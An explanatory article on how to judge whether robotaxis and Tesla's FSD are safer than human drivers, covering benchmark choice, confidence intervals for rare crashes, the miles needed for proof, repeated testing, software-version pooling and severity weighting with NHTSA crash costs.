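Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, and a newer car can prevent some crashes whoever is driving. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined this in a joint study of third-party insurance claims for damage or injury. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarizes the results. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, there were nine property-damage claims and two injury claims against Waymo, 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers in the same regions. Compared with drivers of recent models, which have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and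 90%.

The nine property claims are 12% of the 75 expected from all drivers and 14% of the 64 expected from drivers of recent cars. So the recent cars had about 14% fewer property claims than average, and the same calculation gives about 20% fewer injury claims. Some of that difference may be due to the cars' owners rather than the cars.

If newer cars also have 20% fewer injury crashes, Waymo's 82% reduction falls to 78%. Using Goodall's attentive driver as the benchmark as well lowers it to about 67%, assuming the two effects multiply. Neither adjustment comes close to explaining Waymo's result.

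The claims data have limits too. The 92% reduction is based on two injury claims, and a third would have lowered it to 88%. Liability claims also depend on who was to blame, so they are less informative about crashes that other drivers cause. But the claims data have different weaknesses from police reports and still point to a large reduction.

Vehicle age matters much more in Tesla's claims. Tesla cites an average age of 12.6 years for vehicles on North American roads, and many cars of that age lack the safety features of a new Tesla. Koopman analyzed the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025. Cars using FSD (Supervised) went 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times the US average of 1.5 million. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with active safety features, went 5 million. Cars using FSD went 1.8 times as far per major collision as those Teslas, which means they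 had 44% fewer major collisions per mile.

A person driving a Tesla with FSD off therefore already seems 3.3 times safer than average, although part of that gap comes from Tesla's mismatched crash definitions. The European dashboard compares Teslas only with one another, and gives these rate ratios for major collisions with FSD in North America:

| Road class | Against older Teslas without active safety | Against Teslas with active safety |
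|---|---|---|
| Arterials | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Urban collectors | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 0.29 | 0.60 |

On arterials, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about a third of the collision rate of older Teslas (0.10 ÷ 0.31 = 0.32). On the other two road classes, they had about half the rate. Much of the difference between FSD and the older cars therefore exists before anyone turns FSD on.

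Tesla argues that its older cars are the best match for the average vehicle on the road. That makes them a reasonable benchmark for someone replacing an old car with a new Tesla. An owner deciding whether to turn on FSD needs the comparison with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features. Even that comparison may favor FSD slightly, because the FSD figures cover only cars with the recent Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group appears to include older hardware.

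### A human and a machine together

When FSD is on, a person in the driver's seat is still responsible for catching its mistakes, so the crash rate reflects the performance of both. Suppose one system would crash 100 times per million miles unsupervised, and its supervisors prevent 99 of those crashes. Another would crash 10 times, and its less watchful supervisors prevent 9. Both would have a record of one crash per million miles, but without supervision the first system would crash ten times as often as the second.

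Goodall notes that safety drivers testing automated cars in California made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. Most of those takeovers probably didn't prevent a crash, but nobody can tell from the crash record how many did. In Chen and Shladover's data, automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human Uber drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's crash rate was slightly lower than that and Cruise's was about four times as high. The supervised figure pools several companies, so it doesn't show how either company's rate changed when the safety drivers were removed, but it would have been a poor predictor of Cruise's rate without them.

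Tesla itself attributes FSD's low collision rates partly to drivers' ability to take over and to the monitoring that keeps them attentive. Comparing FSD on with FSD off is still the right test for an owner who will be supervising it. But the comparison is not evidence that the car would be safe with nobody at the wheel, however many miles it covers.

### Whose driving does the machine replace?

A city has good reason to compare self-driving cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, since replacing drunk drivers is one of the technology's main benefits.

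Goodall objects that a car only as safe as the average driver would be "somewhere between drunk and sober", and considers it irresponsible to introduce one. Goodall concedes that society accepts some of this risk, since new cars aren't required to have alcohol locks or speed limiters. But tolerating a danger that is hard to police is different from licensing a company to reproduce it across a fleet.

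The all-drivers benchmark also assumes that robotaxis replace a cross-section of driving, but they may instead replace sober taxi drivers or buses. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* makes this point about public transport, citing transport researcher Todd Litman's finding that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders.

In an invented city, private cars have 4 injury crashes per million passenger miles, ride-hailing cars have 3 and buses have 0.2. If half of robotaxi travel replaces ride-hailing, a fifth replaces private cars and the rest replaces buses, the replaced travel has a rate of 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.36 injury crashes per million passenger miles. A robotaxi with a rate of 3 would be 25% below private cars but 27% above the travel it replaced. If Waymo's ratio of 0.18 applied to the private-car rate, the robotaxi's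 rate would be 0.72, which is 69% below the travel it replaced.

The replaced trips could also be riskier than average, for instance if people take robotaxis home from bars instead of driving drunk. Crash data can't settle this, because they don't show how passengers would otherwise have traveled.

Passengers may also use themselves as the benchmark. In a survey of 504 people that Goodall reviews, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 74% of drivers and wanted automated cars to be about 9 percentile points safer than that. It is nearly impossible to convert that preference into a crash rate. Most individual drivers have no crashes in any period that researchers can observe, so researchers can't use crash records to tell a very good driver from a lucky one.

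British law requires both kinds of comparison. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the Automated Vehicles Act gives the government's safety principles two aims. Self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The system in the drunk-driving example, with 15% fewer serious crashes than average but 4% more than sober drivers, could meet the second aim and fail the first. A system that drove carefully but mostly took passengers off buses could do the reverse.

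The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* describes careful drivers by their behavior, such as anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. The government hasn't tried to calculate a crash rate for them. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation was due to close on 9 September and that the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027. Defining careful driving by behavior avoids the need for the missing mileage data, but officials then have to judge how many crashes good behavior in tests would prevent.

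## How much evidence is enough to show that the AI is safer?

Even if a company counts the right crashes, compares driving on similar roads and chooses a sensible benchmark, its system can look safer than human drivers by luck. Suppose human drivers would average four injury crashes over the distance a small fleet has covered. A fleet that drives as safely as they do will have two or fewer about 24% of the time, and its operator could then truthfully report at least 50% fewer crashes.

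The 24% comes from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, and μ is the number expected (the rate multiplied by the exposure), the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

If the expected count is μ, the actual count typically differs from it by about the square root of μ through chance alone. That difference is about 10, or 10%, when the expected count is 100, and about 2, or 50%, when it is 4.

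The observed count gives a 95% confidence interval for the expected count. The upper limit is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of a result this low or lower, and the lower limit is the expected count that would give a 2.5% chance of a result this high or higher.

| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected number |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
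| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing these limits by the number of events expected at the human rate gives an interval for the rate ratio.

### What a record without deaths can show

With no events at all, the formula shrinks to P(0) = e^(−μ). Setting this to 5% gives μ = 3.0, so a fleet with a clean record can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below

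3 ÷ exposure

(The table has 3.7 for zero events because its intervals allow for error in both directions, with 2.5% on each side.)

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. At the time, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show a lower death rate, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3.0 divided by the human rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show an injury rate below the human one.

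Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

A short record with no fatal crashes is easy to overrate. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied for IIHS. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million, so we would expect 1.1 over Waymo's distance at the human rate. A fleet with that rate would have no fatal crashes over the same distance a third of the time, and the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3 ÷ 1.1, or 2.7 times the human rate.

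Similarly, Tesla tells European regulators that its engineers drove over 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions due to FSD (Supervised). The 95% upper bound on the rate of such collisions is 3.8 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have between 0.2 and 1.0 major collisions per million miles, depending on the road. At those rates, manual driving would average fewer than one major collision over the same distance, so the European record provides almost no evidence about major collisions.

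### Why small improvements need so many miles

Any realistic fleet will have some crashes, so the more useful question is how far it must drive to show that its rate is lower than the human one. The answer depends on statistical power, the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement (0.2 for 20%), the formula that Kalra and Paddock use can be written as

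miles needed = 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H)

The 6.2 corresponds to 95% confidence and 80% power.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| A rate 20% lower, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

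Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and a system 20% safer would cause about 99. The system's count would typically vary by about 10 through chance, and the gap of 25 is about two and a half times that. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that 5 billion miles would give 50% power, so a study that long would miss a real 20% improvement half the time.

Because A is squared, small improvements take many more miles to demonstrate. Halving the improvement halves the gap between the AI's rate and the human rate, but chance variation in the measured rate shrinks only with the square root of the miles driven, so the fleet has to drive roughly four times as far. Showing a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles, while showing an 80% improvement would take only about 580 million. The second figure uses exact Poisson probabilities because the formula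 above is unreliable for small counts.

Statistical power depends on the number of events and the size of the difference. Waymo has driven more than enough miles to show a large reduction in injuries, but a company whose cars are 10% safer than people may never be able to prove it from data on deaths. Kalra and Paddock note that fewer miles might be enough if regulators asked only for proof that a system isn't much worse than people, the standard some medical trials use.

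The report's most quoted durations assume a fleet of 100 cars. On a safety engineers' mailing list, a contributor to the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* asked why anyone should assume so few, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover in 14 years what RAND's fleet would cover in 400. That criticism is fair, but a larger fleet would still have to drive the same number of miles. Waymo drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

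### Billions of human miles don't help

Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year, which can make its results look premature. But the uncertainty in a rate ratio depends on the number of events on each side. If the system has *a* events and the human benchmark has *b*, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is about

√(1/a + 1/b)

The IIHS comparison has 64 Waymo crashes and about 900,000 human ones. The reciprocals of these counts are 0.0156 and 0.000001, and the square root of their sum is 0.125, which is the standard error of the log of the ratio. Multiplying and dividing the ratio of 0.32 by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives approximately the published interval of 0.25 to 0.40. With only 1,000 human crashes at the same rate, the interval would have been practically the same.

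Waymo's earlier results show the same thing. Its cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, 71% fewer than the human benchmark. When Waymo varied the human mileage in the calculation, the interval hardly changed above 100 million miles, and the reduction would have been statistically significant with only 10 million. Once the benchmark contains a few thousand crashes, only more driving by the automated fleet will narrow the interval much.

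### Two crashes in Austin

The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had 3% more crashes than human drivers in Austin, but this result is based on 2 crashes in 0.555 million miles. Human drivers would have had 1.93 crashes over that distance. Dividing the 95% confidence limits for two events by 1.93 gives a ratio between 0.13 and 3.7, so Waymo's cars might have been crashing anywhere from 87% less often than people to nearly four times as often.

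Even zero crashes there could not have shown that Waymo was safer, because the upper limit would still have been 3.7 ÷ 1.93 = 1.9, almost twice the human rate. Anyone could have calculated this from the mileage before looking at the crash reports. A city with so little driving is better left out of a table of results.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin. Its own figures imply 11 injury crashes against about 68 expected, a reduction of 84% with an interval from 71% to 92%. This shows how quickly the uncertainty shrinks when a fleet grows nearly fortyfold, but it doesn't establish the earlier crash rate, because the outcome and benchmark differ from those in the IIHS study.

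### Three serious crashes

Waymo's largest claimed reduction is 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The counts below are inferred from the company's published rates, mileage and percentages, and the intervals treat the benchmark as exact.

| City | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 41% to 99.7% fewer |
| San Francisco | 32.6 | 2 | 94% | 78% to 99% fewer |
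| Los Angeles | 10.1 | 0 | 100% | at least 63% fewer |
| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | 100% fewer to 3% more |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | 100% fewer to 94% more |
| All five | 57.9 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% fewer |

Three crashes are enough for a strong conclusion here because 58 were expected, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Even the low end of the interval is an 85% reduction. If two crashes whose severity Waymo hadn't yet confirmed also proved serious, the interval would run from 80% to 97%.

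Some of the weakest evidence comes from cities where Waymo had no serious crashes. Its 100% reduction in Atlanta is compatible with a true serious-crash rate nearly double that of human drivers, while its 90% reduction in Phoenix, where it had one serious crash, is statistically significant.

### How many people have died?

Waymo says it doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. News reports and crash records show at least two fatal crashes involving its driverless cars in the five cities by the end of June 2026.

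NBC Bay Area described a January 2025 collision in San Francisco as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. According to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, a Tesla traveling at about 95 miles an hour hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a 27-year-old man died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo. According to Waymo's account, reported in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), its car was yielding to a pedestrian during a right turn, and another vehicle hit the rider less than a second after that collision and drove away.

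A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo's latest data end before then and don't cover Dallas. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

At the IIHS rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were in two, which gives a ratio of 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.2. Their fatal crash rate could therefore be anywhere from 96% lower than that of human drivers to about 20% higher.

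That benchmark is rough because it covers whole urban areas from 2021 to 2024, leaves out Atlanta and includes trucks and motorcycles. If the true human rate where Waymo drives is over 21% higher than the benchmark, the reduction becomes statistically significant. If the count is missing a death, the evidence for a reduction becomes weaker. The evidence leans towards fewer fatal crashes but doesn't establish a reduction.

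The 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't settle the matter. That category includes deaths, but nearly all the evidence for the reduction comes from injuries that people survived. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes are probably two of the three serious crashes in Waymo's data. If so, Waymo's cars had one nonfatal serious crash, against about 52 expected, and two fatal ones, against about six expected.

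Other drivers seem to have caused both deaths, and a stopped car probably could not have avoided a Tesla arriving at 95 miles an hour. The crashes still belong in the count, because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers. But even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit, which suggests a limit on how far fatal crashes can fall while most of the traffic is still human.

Waymo may have a clearer answer soon. With two fatal crashes, its interval would exclude the human rate at about 330 million miles. With a third crash counted, it would take about 400 million miles, which the fleet should reach in early 2027 at its recent pace. These distances are much shorter than RAND's billions of miles because the apparent reduction is much larger than 20% and the benchmark counts vehicles in fatal crashes on city streets, which are more frequent per mile than deaths on all roads.

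### Why the real uncertainty is wider

All these intervals assume that the benchmark is exactly right, crashes are independent, and analysts looked at the data only once, to answer one question. Real comparisons rarely meet these conditions.

**The benchmark is uncertain.** Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, against 1,023 expected, which gives an interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction. If San Francisco's benchmark were replaced with the wider urban area's, which is probably too low, the reduction would fall to 71%, well outside that interval.

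Kalra and Paddock add that the human fatality rate changes over time. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a system that is safer than today's drivers might not be safer than drivers ten years from now. They treated the human rate as known to keep their estimates of the required miles as low as possible, and say that allowing for its uncertainty would raise those estimates.

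**Many self-driving cars can fail together** because a fleet shares its software, maps and data connections, while human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an apparent shutdown of the Chinese service Apollo Go in Wuhan in April 2026. Robotaxis stopped across the city, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

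Suppose a fleet has 12 crashes when 30 were expected, a ratio of 0.4. If the crashes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.21 to 0.70. If they came from four software faults that each caused three crashes, there were only four independent events, and the interval widens to between 0.11 and 1.02. The 60% reduction is then no longer statistically significant.

One collision can count more than once. On 16 November 2026, a speeding car in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. One person had life-threatening injuries. Because Waymo counts crashed vehicles, this collision could add two to a total of three serious crashes.

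A bigger problem is a failure that would affect many cars at once but hasn't happened yet. Exposure to it should be measured in years of fleet operation rather than miles, because a thousand cars running the same software for a year give only one fleet-year in which a citywide failure could occur. After five years without one, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 a year, or one every 20 months. Adding cars does little to lower that bound, and it increases the number that would fail together.

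Companies analyze their data repeatedly, and each new analysis is another chance for luck to produce a favorable result. If researchers test a system that is exactly as safe as people ten times, at equal intervals as the data grow, the chance that at least one 95% confidence interval will wrongly exclude "no difference" is about 19%. A company that announced its results the first time they became significant would be taking advantage of these extra chances.

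Release notes from Waymo (2025) list six sets of results between September 2024 and September 2025, and the company changed its methods during that time. In October 2024 it added location weighting and a broader definition of injury, which also added crashes to Waymo's own count. In June 2025 it stopped showing comparisons of police-reported crashes on its website, though they remained available to download. Waymo said it did this because police in California record damage-only crashes incompletely, which the IIHS data support.

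Repeatedly checking the data can't explain reductions this large that last this long. Waymo also says it publishes its benchmarks in advance and tests an outcome only after a power calculation suggests the test could detect a difference.

A good check is to look only at the new data at each update. Waymo estimated 35 fewer serious crashes through December 2025, a 92% reduction, and Waymo (2026) reported in June that the reduction was 94% through March. These figures imply that Waymo's count was three in December and still three the following June, while the expected number rose from 38 to 58. So the first half of 2026 apparently brought no confirmed serious crashes, against about 20 expected. That alone is strong evidence of at least an 80% reduction.

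**Comparing many subgroups can produce false differences.** If a system is no different from people in 20 independent categories, and each is tested at a 5% error rate, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. A simple correction is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which widens each confidence interval.

Small subgroups can also produce false alarms. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure came from three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to 269% higher, so it was not good evidence of a problem with cyclists. Waymo's much larger data set had 9 cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected, though the two studies count different crashes.

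A large overall reduction in crashes doesn't show that every kind of crash has become less common. Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected. That is 31% fewer, but the interval runs from 68% fewer to 31% more, so Waymo has yet to show an improvement in one of the most dangerous kinds of collision.

### Should old software count?

Most of Waymo's published results combine every driverless mile since 2020, although the software has changed many times. In the insurance-pricing paper, Jang argues that each release changes the risk abruptly, whereas a population of human drivers changes slowly. Data from only the latest version would be the most relevant, but there is often too little of it.

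There were apparently no serious crashes from April to June 2026, against about 11 expected. The interval for that period runs from a 66% to a 100% reduction, compared with 85% to 99% for all the years combined. Three months of driving would be useless for comparing deaths, since only about one fatal crash would be expected.

Waymo replies that most of its miles are recent, and that researchers routinely combine different manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic emergency braking. More than a third of Waymo's miles come from the first half of 2026. But combining versions measures the technology's overall effect, and a passenger may care more about the software in the car today.

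Pooling data from before and after a software update can hide a decline in safety. A fleet might have 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over its first 250 million miles, then 1.8 over the next 20 million after a bad update. The combined rate would be 0.69, only 15% higher than before the update, even though the current rate has tripled. The last 20 million miles alone would make the problem obvious, with 36 crashes instead of the 12 expected at the earlier rate.

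Small changes are harder to detect. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell 33%, from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise, and the mix of cities also changed. The software may have improved a good deal, but these data aren't enough to establish that.

A sensible compromise is to use longer reporting periods for rarer outcomes. A fleet the size of Waymo's has enough injury crashes to report them every few months, while deaths have to be pooled over years. Jang uses a more formal method called partial pooling, in which each estimate is a weighted average of a group's own record and the overall record. The more crashes a group has, the more weight its own record gets. In an analysis of 648 Waymo crashes, the weight on each city's own record was between 0.12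 and 0.46, so even the estimate for the city with the most crashes relied mostly on the overall record.

### Ways around the shortage of crashes

Hard braking and other near misses happen far more often than crashes, so they produce narrow intervals quickly. Tesla reports that cars using FSD (Supervised) have 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking, depending on road type, and 83% to 95% fewer episodes of harsh acceleration than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

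Using these figures as evidence about crashes assumes that crashes fall in proportion to near misses. That assumption does not hold in Tesla's own data, where major collisions fell by only 40% to 69%, so the share of collisions that remained was about twice the share of emergency braking that remained. Part of the reason may be that software can brake early and smoothly for the hazards it recognizes, which prevents many alarms, and still hit one it misses. Near misses are useful for finding problems and comparing software versions, but before they can be used as evidence about crashes, someone has to show how well they predict crashes for that particular system.

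Simulation is another source of evidence. Waymo used 91 simulations to reconstruct the fatal crashes in Chandler, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo autonomous vehicle simulation car crash deaths*. The results depend on how accurately the simulator models the road and other people's reactions. Waymo also used this simulator to train and evaluate its software, so the software might do better there than on the street.

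Even a perfect replay of human crashes would supply only the first part of this sum:

rate ratio = share of human crashes that remain + new crashes the software causes

The software's fatal crash rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is the sum of two terms. The first is the share of human fatal crashes that the software fails to avoid, and the second is the rate of new fatal crashes that it causes, relative to the human rate. If the software avoids 90% of the fatal crashes that people have, the first term is 0.1. But if it also causes new fatal crashes at 90% of the human rate, the total is 1, and the software is no safer than people. Developers have to estimate the second term from driving or from simulations designed to find the software's own mistakes.

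Bayesian methods combine the crash record with a prior, a statement of what somebody believed before seeing it. In the simplest version, the prior works like extra data:

estimated ratio = (prior events + observed events) ÷ (prior expected + expected)

The same crash record can give very different estimates depending on the prior. Waymo has had two fatal crashes against six expected. A skeptic who believes the software is no better than people might start with a prior worth four crashes against four expected. Adding Waymo's record gives 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, or 40% fewer fatal crashes than expected. An optimist who thinks deaths should fall as much as serious injuries might start with one against 20, which gives 3 ÷ 26 = 0.12, or 88% fewer.

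Jang ran into this problem when predicting crash rates for cities where Waymo had never driven. A common default prior produced intervals that spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a tighter prior. The narrower intervals therefore depend partly on that choice as well as on the crashes.

There is still a good argument for using priors. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, written in the same mailing-list thread by a researcher who co-wrote a reply to Kalra and Paddock, argues that RAND's calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a vehicle without "abundant precautions", and the researcher thinks it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. Engineering evidence should count for something, but a company that relies on it to claim fewer deaths should publish the prior, explain where it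 came from, and show what a skeptic would conclude from the same crashes.

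## How should minor and grave harms be weighed together?

A scraped bumper and a fatal crash each add one to a total crash count. Suppose human drivers would have 990 scrapes and 10 fatal crashes over some distance, while a driving system has 490 scrapes and 20 fatal crashes over the same distance. The system has 49% fewer crashes in total but twice as many fatal ones.

Minor events make up much of any total count of incidents. For example, 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects barely changed either vehicle's speed. *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023), written for NHTSA, estimates the cost of every kind of harm from US crashes. Crashes that hurt nobody damaged 19.3 million vehicles in 2019 but made up 7% of the total cost, while the year's 36,500 deaths made up 30%.

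### The police injury scale

American police grade the injuries of each person in a crash on the KABCO scale: K for killed, A for an incapacitating injury, B for a lesser injury, C for a possible injury such as a complaint of pain, and O for no injury. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" outcome covers K and A.

Researchers usually count injuries at or above a given severity, because counting one level alone can make a dangerous system look good. Suppose human drivers would have 10 serious crashes and 2 fatal ones, and a system has 4 serious and 8 fatal. Counting only the serious crashes shows a 60% reduction, because six crashes that would have been serious were fatal instead. Counting serious and fatal crashes together gives 12 for both the human drivers and the system, so there is no reduction.

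The combined count still doesn't reveal that deaths have quadrupled. For that, an analyst has to report deaths separately or give them more weight.

### Choosing the weights

A severity-weighted rate multiplies the rate at each level of harm by a weight and adds the results:

severity-weighted rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Each r is the rate of harms at one level, and each w expresses how bad one such harm is. In the invented figures below, a serious injury always has a tenth the weight of a death.

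| Per 100 million miles | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury crashes | 200 | 300 |
| Serious injury crashes | 20 | 15 |
| Fatal crashes | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 224 | 317 |
| Weighted 1, 2 and 20 | 320 | 370 |
| Weighted 1, 4 and 40 | 440 | 440 |
| Weighted 1, 10 and 100 | 800 | 650 |

System X has 29% fewer injury crashes. It also has less weighted harm if a death is as bad as 20 minor injuries, but more if a death is as bad as 100, with the ranking flipping at 40. Two people could therefore accept every number in the first three rows and still disagree about which system is safer, because they weigh deaths against minor injuries differently.

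Counting crashes without choosing severity weights still assigns them implicitly. A plain total gives every crash a weight of 1, and a count of crashes at or above some severity level gives those below it a weight of zero.

Road engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. The Federal Highway Administration's *Crash Cost Estimates by Maximum Police-Reported Injury Severity Within Selected Crash Geometries* (2005) notes that a safety measure can reduce some types of crash and increase others. If those types differ in severity, comparing crash frequencies gives a false picture of whether the measure worked. The agency therefore published a cost for each level of crash severity.

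### NHTSA's crash costs as weights

Blincoe and colleagues give these costs per person, in 2019 dollars:

| Police grade | Economic cost | Cost including lost quality of life | Relative to a possible injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| K (killed) | $1,606,644 | $11,258,495 | 103 |
| A (incapacitating) | $143,352 | $919,740 | 8.4 |
| B (lesser injury) | $37,195 | $199,814 | 1.8 |
| C (possible injury) | $22,659 | $109,154 | 1 |
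| O (no injury) | $6,191 | $15,113 | 0.14 |

The economic cost covers medical care, emergency services, lost earnings and housework, insurance administration, legal fees, disruption at work, traffic congestion and property damage. The larger figure adds the value of lost years of life and of years lived in worse health. Economists estimate this value from what people pay to make themselves safer. This value makes up 86% of the cost of a death.

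If each crash in the invented example hurts one person, and the minor injuries are grade C, then by NHTSA's weights System X causes about 85 cents of harm per mile and System Y about 69 cents. Y is safer by that measure.

The weight given to each harm depends heavily on which costs are counted. Medical care averages $36,946 for someone with a grade A injury but $17,289 for someone who dies. An insurer that weighted crashes by medical bills alone would therefore record a saving when a system killed people instead of causing grade A injuries.

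Raising the price of a life changes the relative weights less than one might expect, because the costs of injuries rise too. In a sensitivity test, Blincoe and colleagues raise the cost of a death to $15.6 million, which makes a death equal to about 207 injuries that doctors grade as minor, instead of 186. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives figures for 2024 that are 26% to 28% higher than NHTSA's at every grade, from $19,000 for no injury to $14,393,000 for a death. Raising all the weights by the same percentage leaves a rate ratio unchanged, so the two sets would almost always rank two systems in the same order. But the sets match so closely that they probably share a source, so their agreement is weak support for either.

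A more basic objection is that under these weights 103 possible injuries count as much as one death, and some people would reject any such exchange. They can compare deaths separately, but they need far more miles of driving to reach a conclusion.

### Two deaths and 180 other injury crashes

Weighting harms by severity makes an estimate less precise, because the outcomes with the most weight are also the rarest. Waymo's record through June 2026 shows how much precision can be lost. The table uses the counts worked out earlier and treats every injury below grade A as grade C.

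| Worst injury in the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rates | Waymo, $ million | Human drivers, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 2 | 6 | 22.5 | 67.6 |
| Serious | 1 | 52 | 0.9 | 47.8 |
| Other | 179 | 965 | 19.5 | 105.3 |
| Total | 182 | 1,023 | 43.0 | 220.7 |

Weighted harm is 81% lower, almost the same as the reduction in the plain count. (Treating the lesser injuries as grade B instead gives 81% too.) But the uncertainty is much larger. If crashes are independent, the variance of a weighted total is approximately

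w₁²n₁ + w₂²n₂ + w₃²n₃ + …

where each n is the number of crashes at one level. Because the weights are squared, the two fatal crashes contribute about 99% of the variance. Chance would typically move the plain count of 182 by about 7%, but it would move the $43 million by about 37%.

The 95% limits for a count of two are 0.24 and 7.2. If these limits replace the two fatal crashes and nothing else changes, the reduction in weighted harm is still large, ranging from 54% to 90%. A heavier weight on deaths would move the result toward the comparison of fatal crashes alone, which can't yet rule out a rate slightly higher than that of human drivers.

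These totals are rough. They apply a per-person cost to each whole crash, so a crash that injures four people is counted as costing no more than one that injures one person. The human benchmark also matches Waymo's streets less closely for fatal crashes than for injuries.

### Injuries with the wrong grade

Any weighting depends on correctly graded injuries, and police officers at the roadside lack the training and equipment to grade them well. Blincoe and colleagues compared police grades, known as KABCO ratings, with a medical scale that runs from 1 for a minor injury to 5 for a critical one. Of the people police graded A, 6% had no injury and 31% had only a minor one. Only about a third had an injury at level 3 or above. Blincoe and colleagues conclude that KABCO ratings "are not very meaningful" and convert them to the medical scale before estimating national costs.

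Errors like these matter less if they affect both sides of a comparison equally. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that human crash databases grade injuries in different ways, which makes equal treatment hard to achieve.

The company's method may undercount Waymo's serious crashes. Waymo requests a police report only if the federal crash report describes the worst injury as serious or fatal, and then counts the crash if the police gave grade A or K. Human crashes need only the police grade to be counted. If a federal report described an injury as moderate and the police gave it grade A, the crash would be missing from Waymo's count, while the same crash between two human drivers would be in the benchmark. This could happen fairly often, since police give grade A to many people with lesser injuries. But even if Waymo's true count were nine instead of three, against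 58 expected, the reduction would be 84%.

### Harms outside the count

Waymo's published comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. For example, if a driver swerves around a badly placed robotaxi and hits a pole, Waymo may have to report the crash to NHTSA but leaves it out of the comparison. This is reasonable because police records don't list untouched vehicles either, so including such crashes on one side only would be unfair. But it means that neither side's rate includes the real harm these crashes cause.

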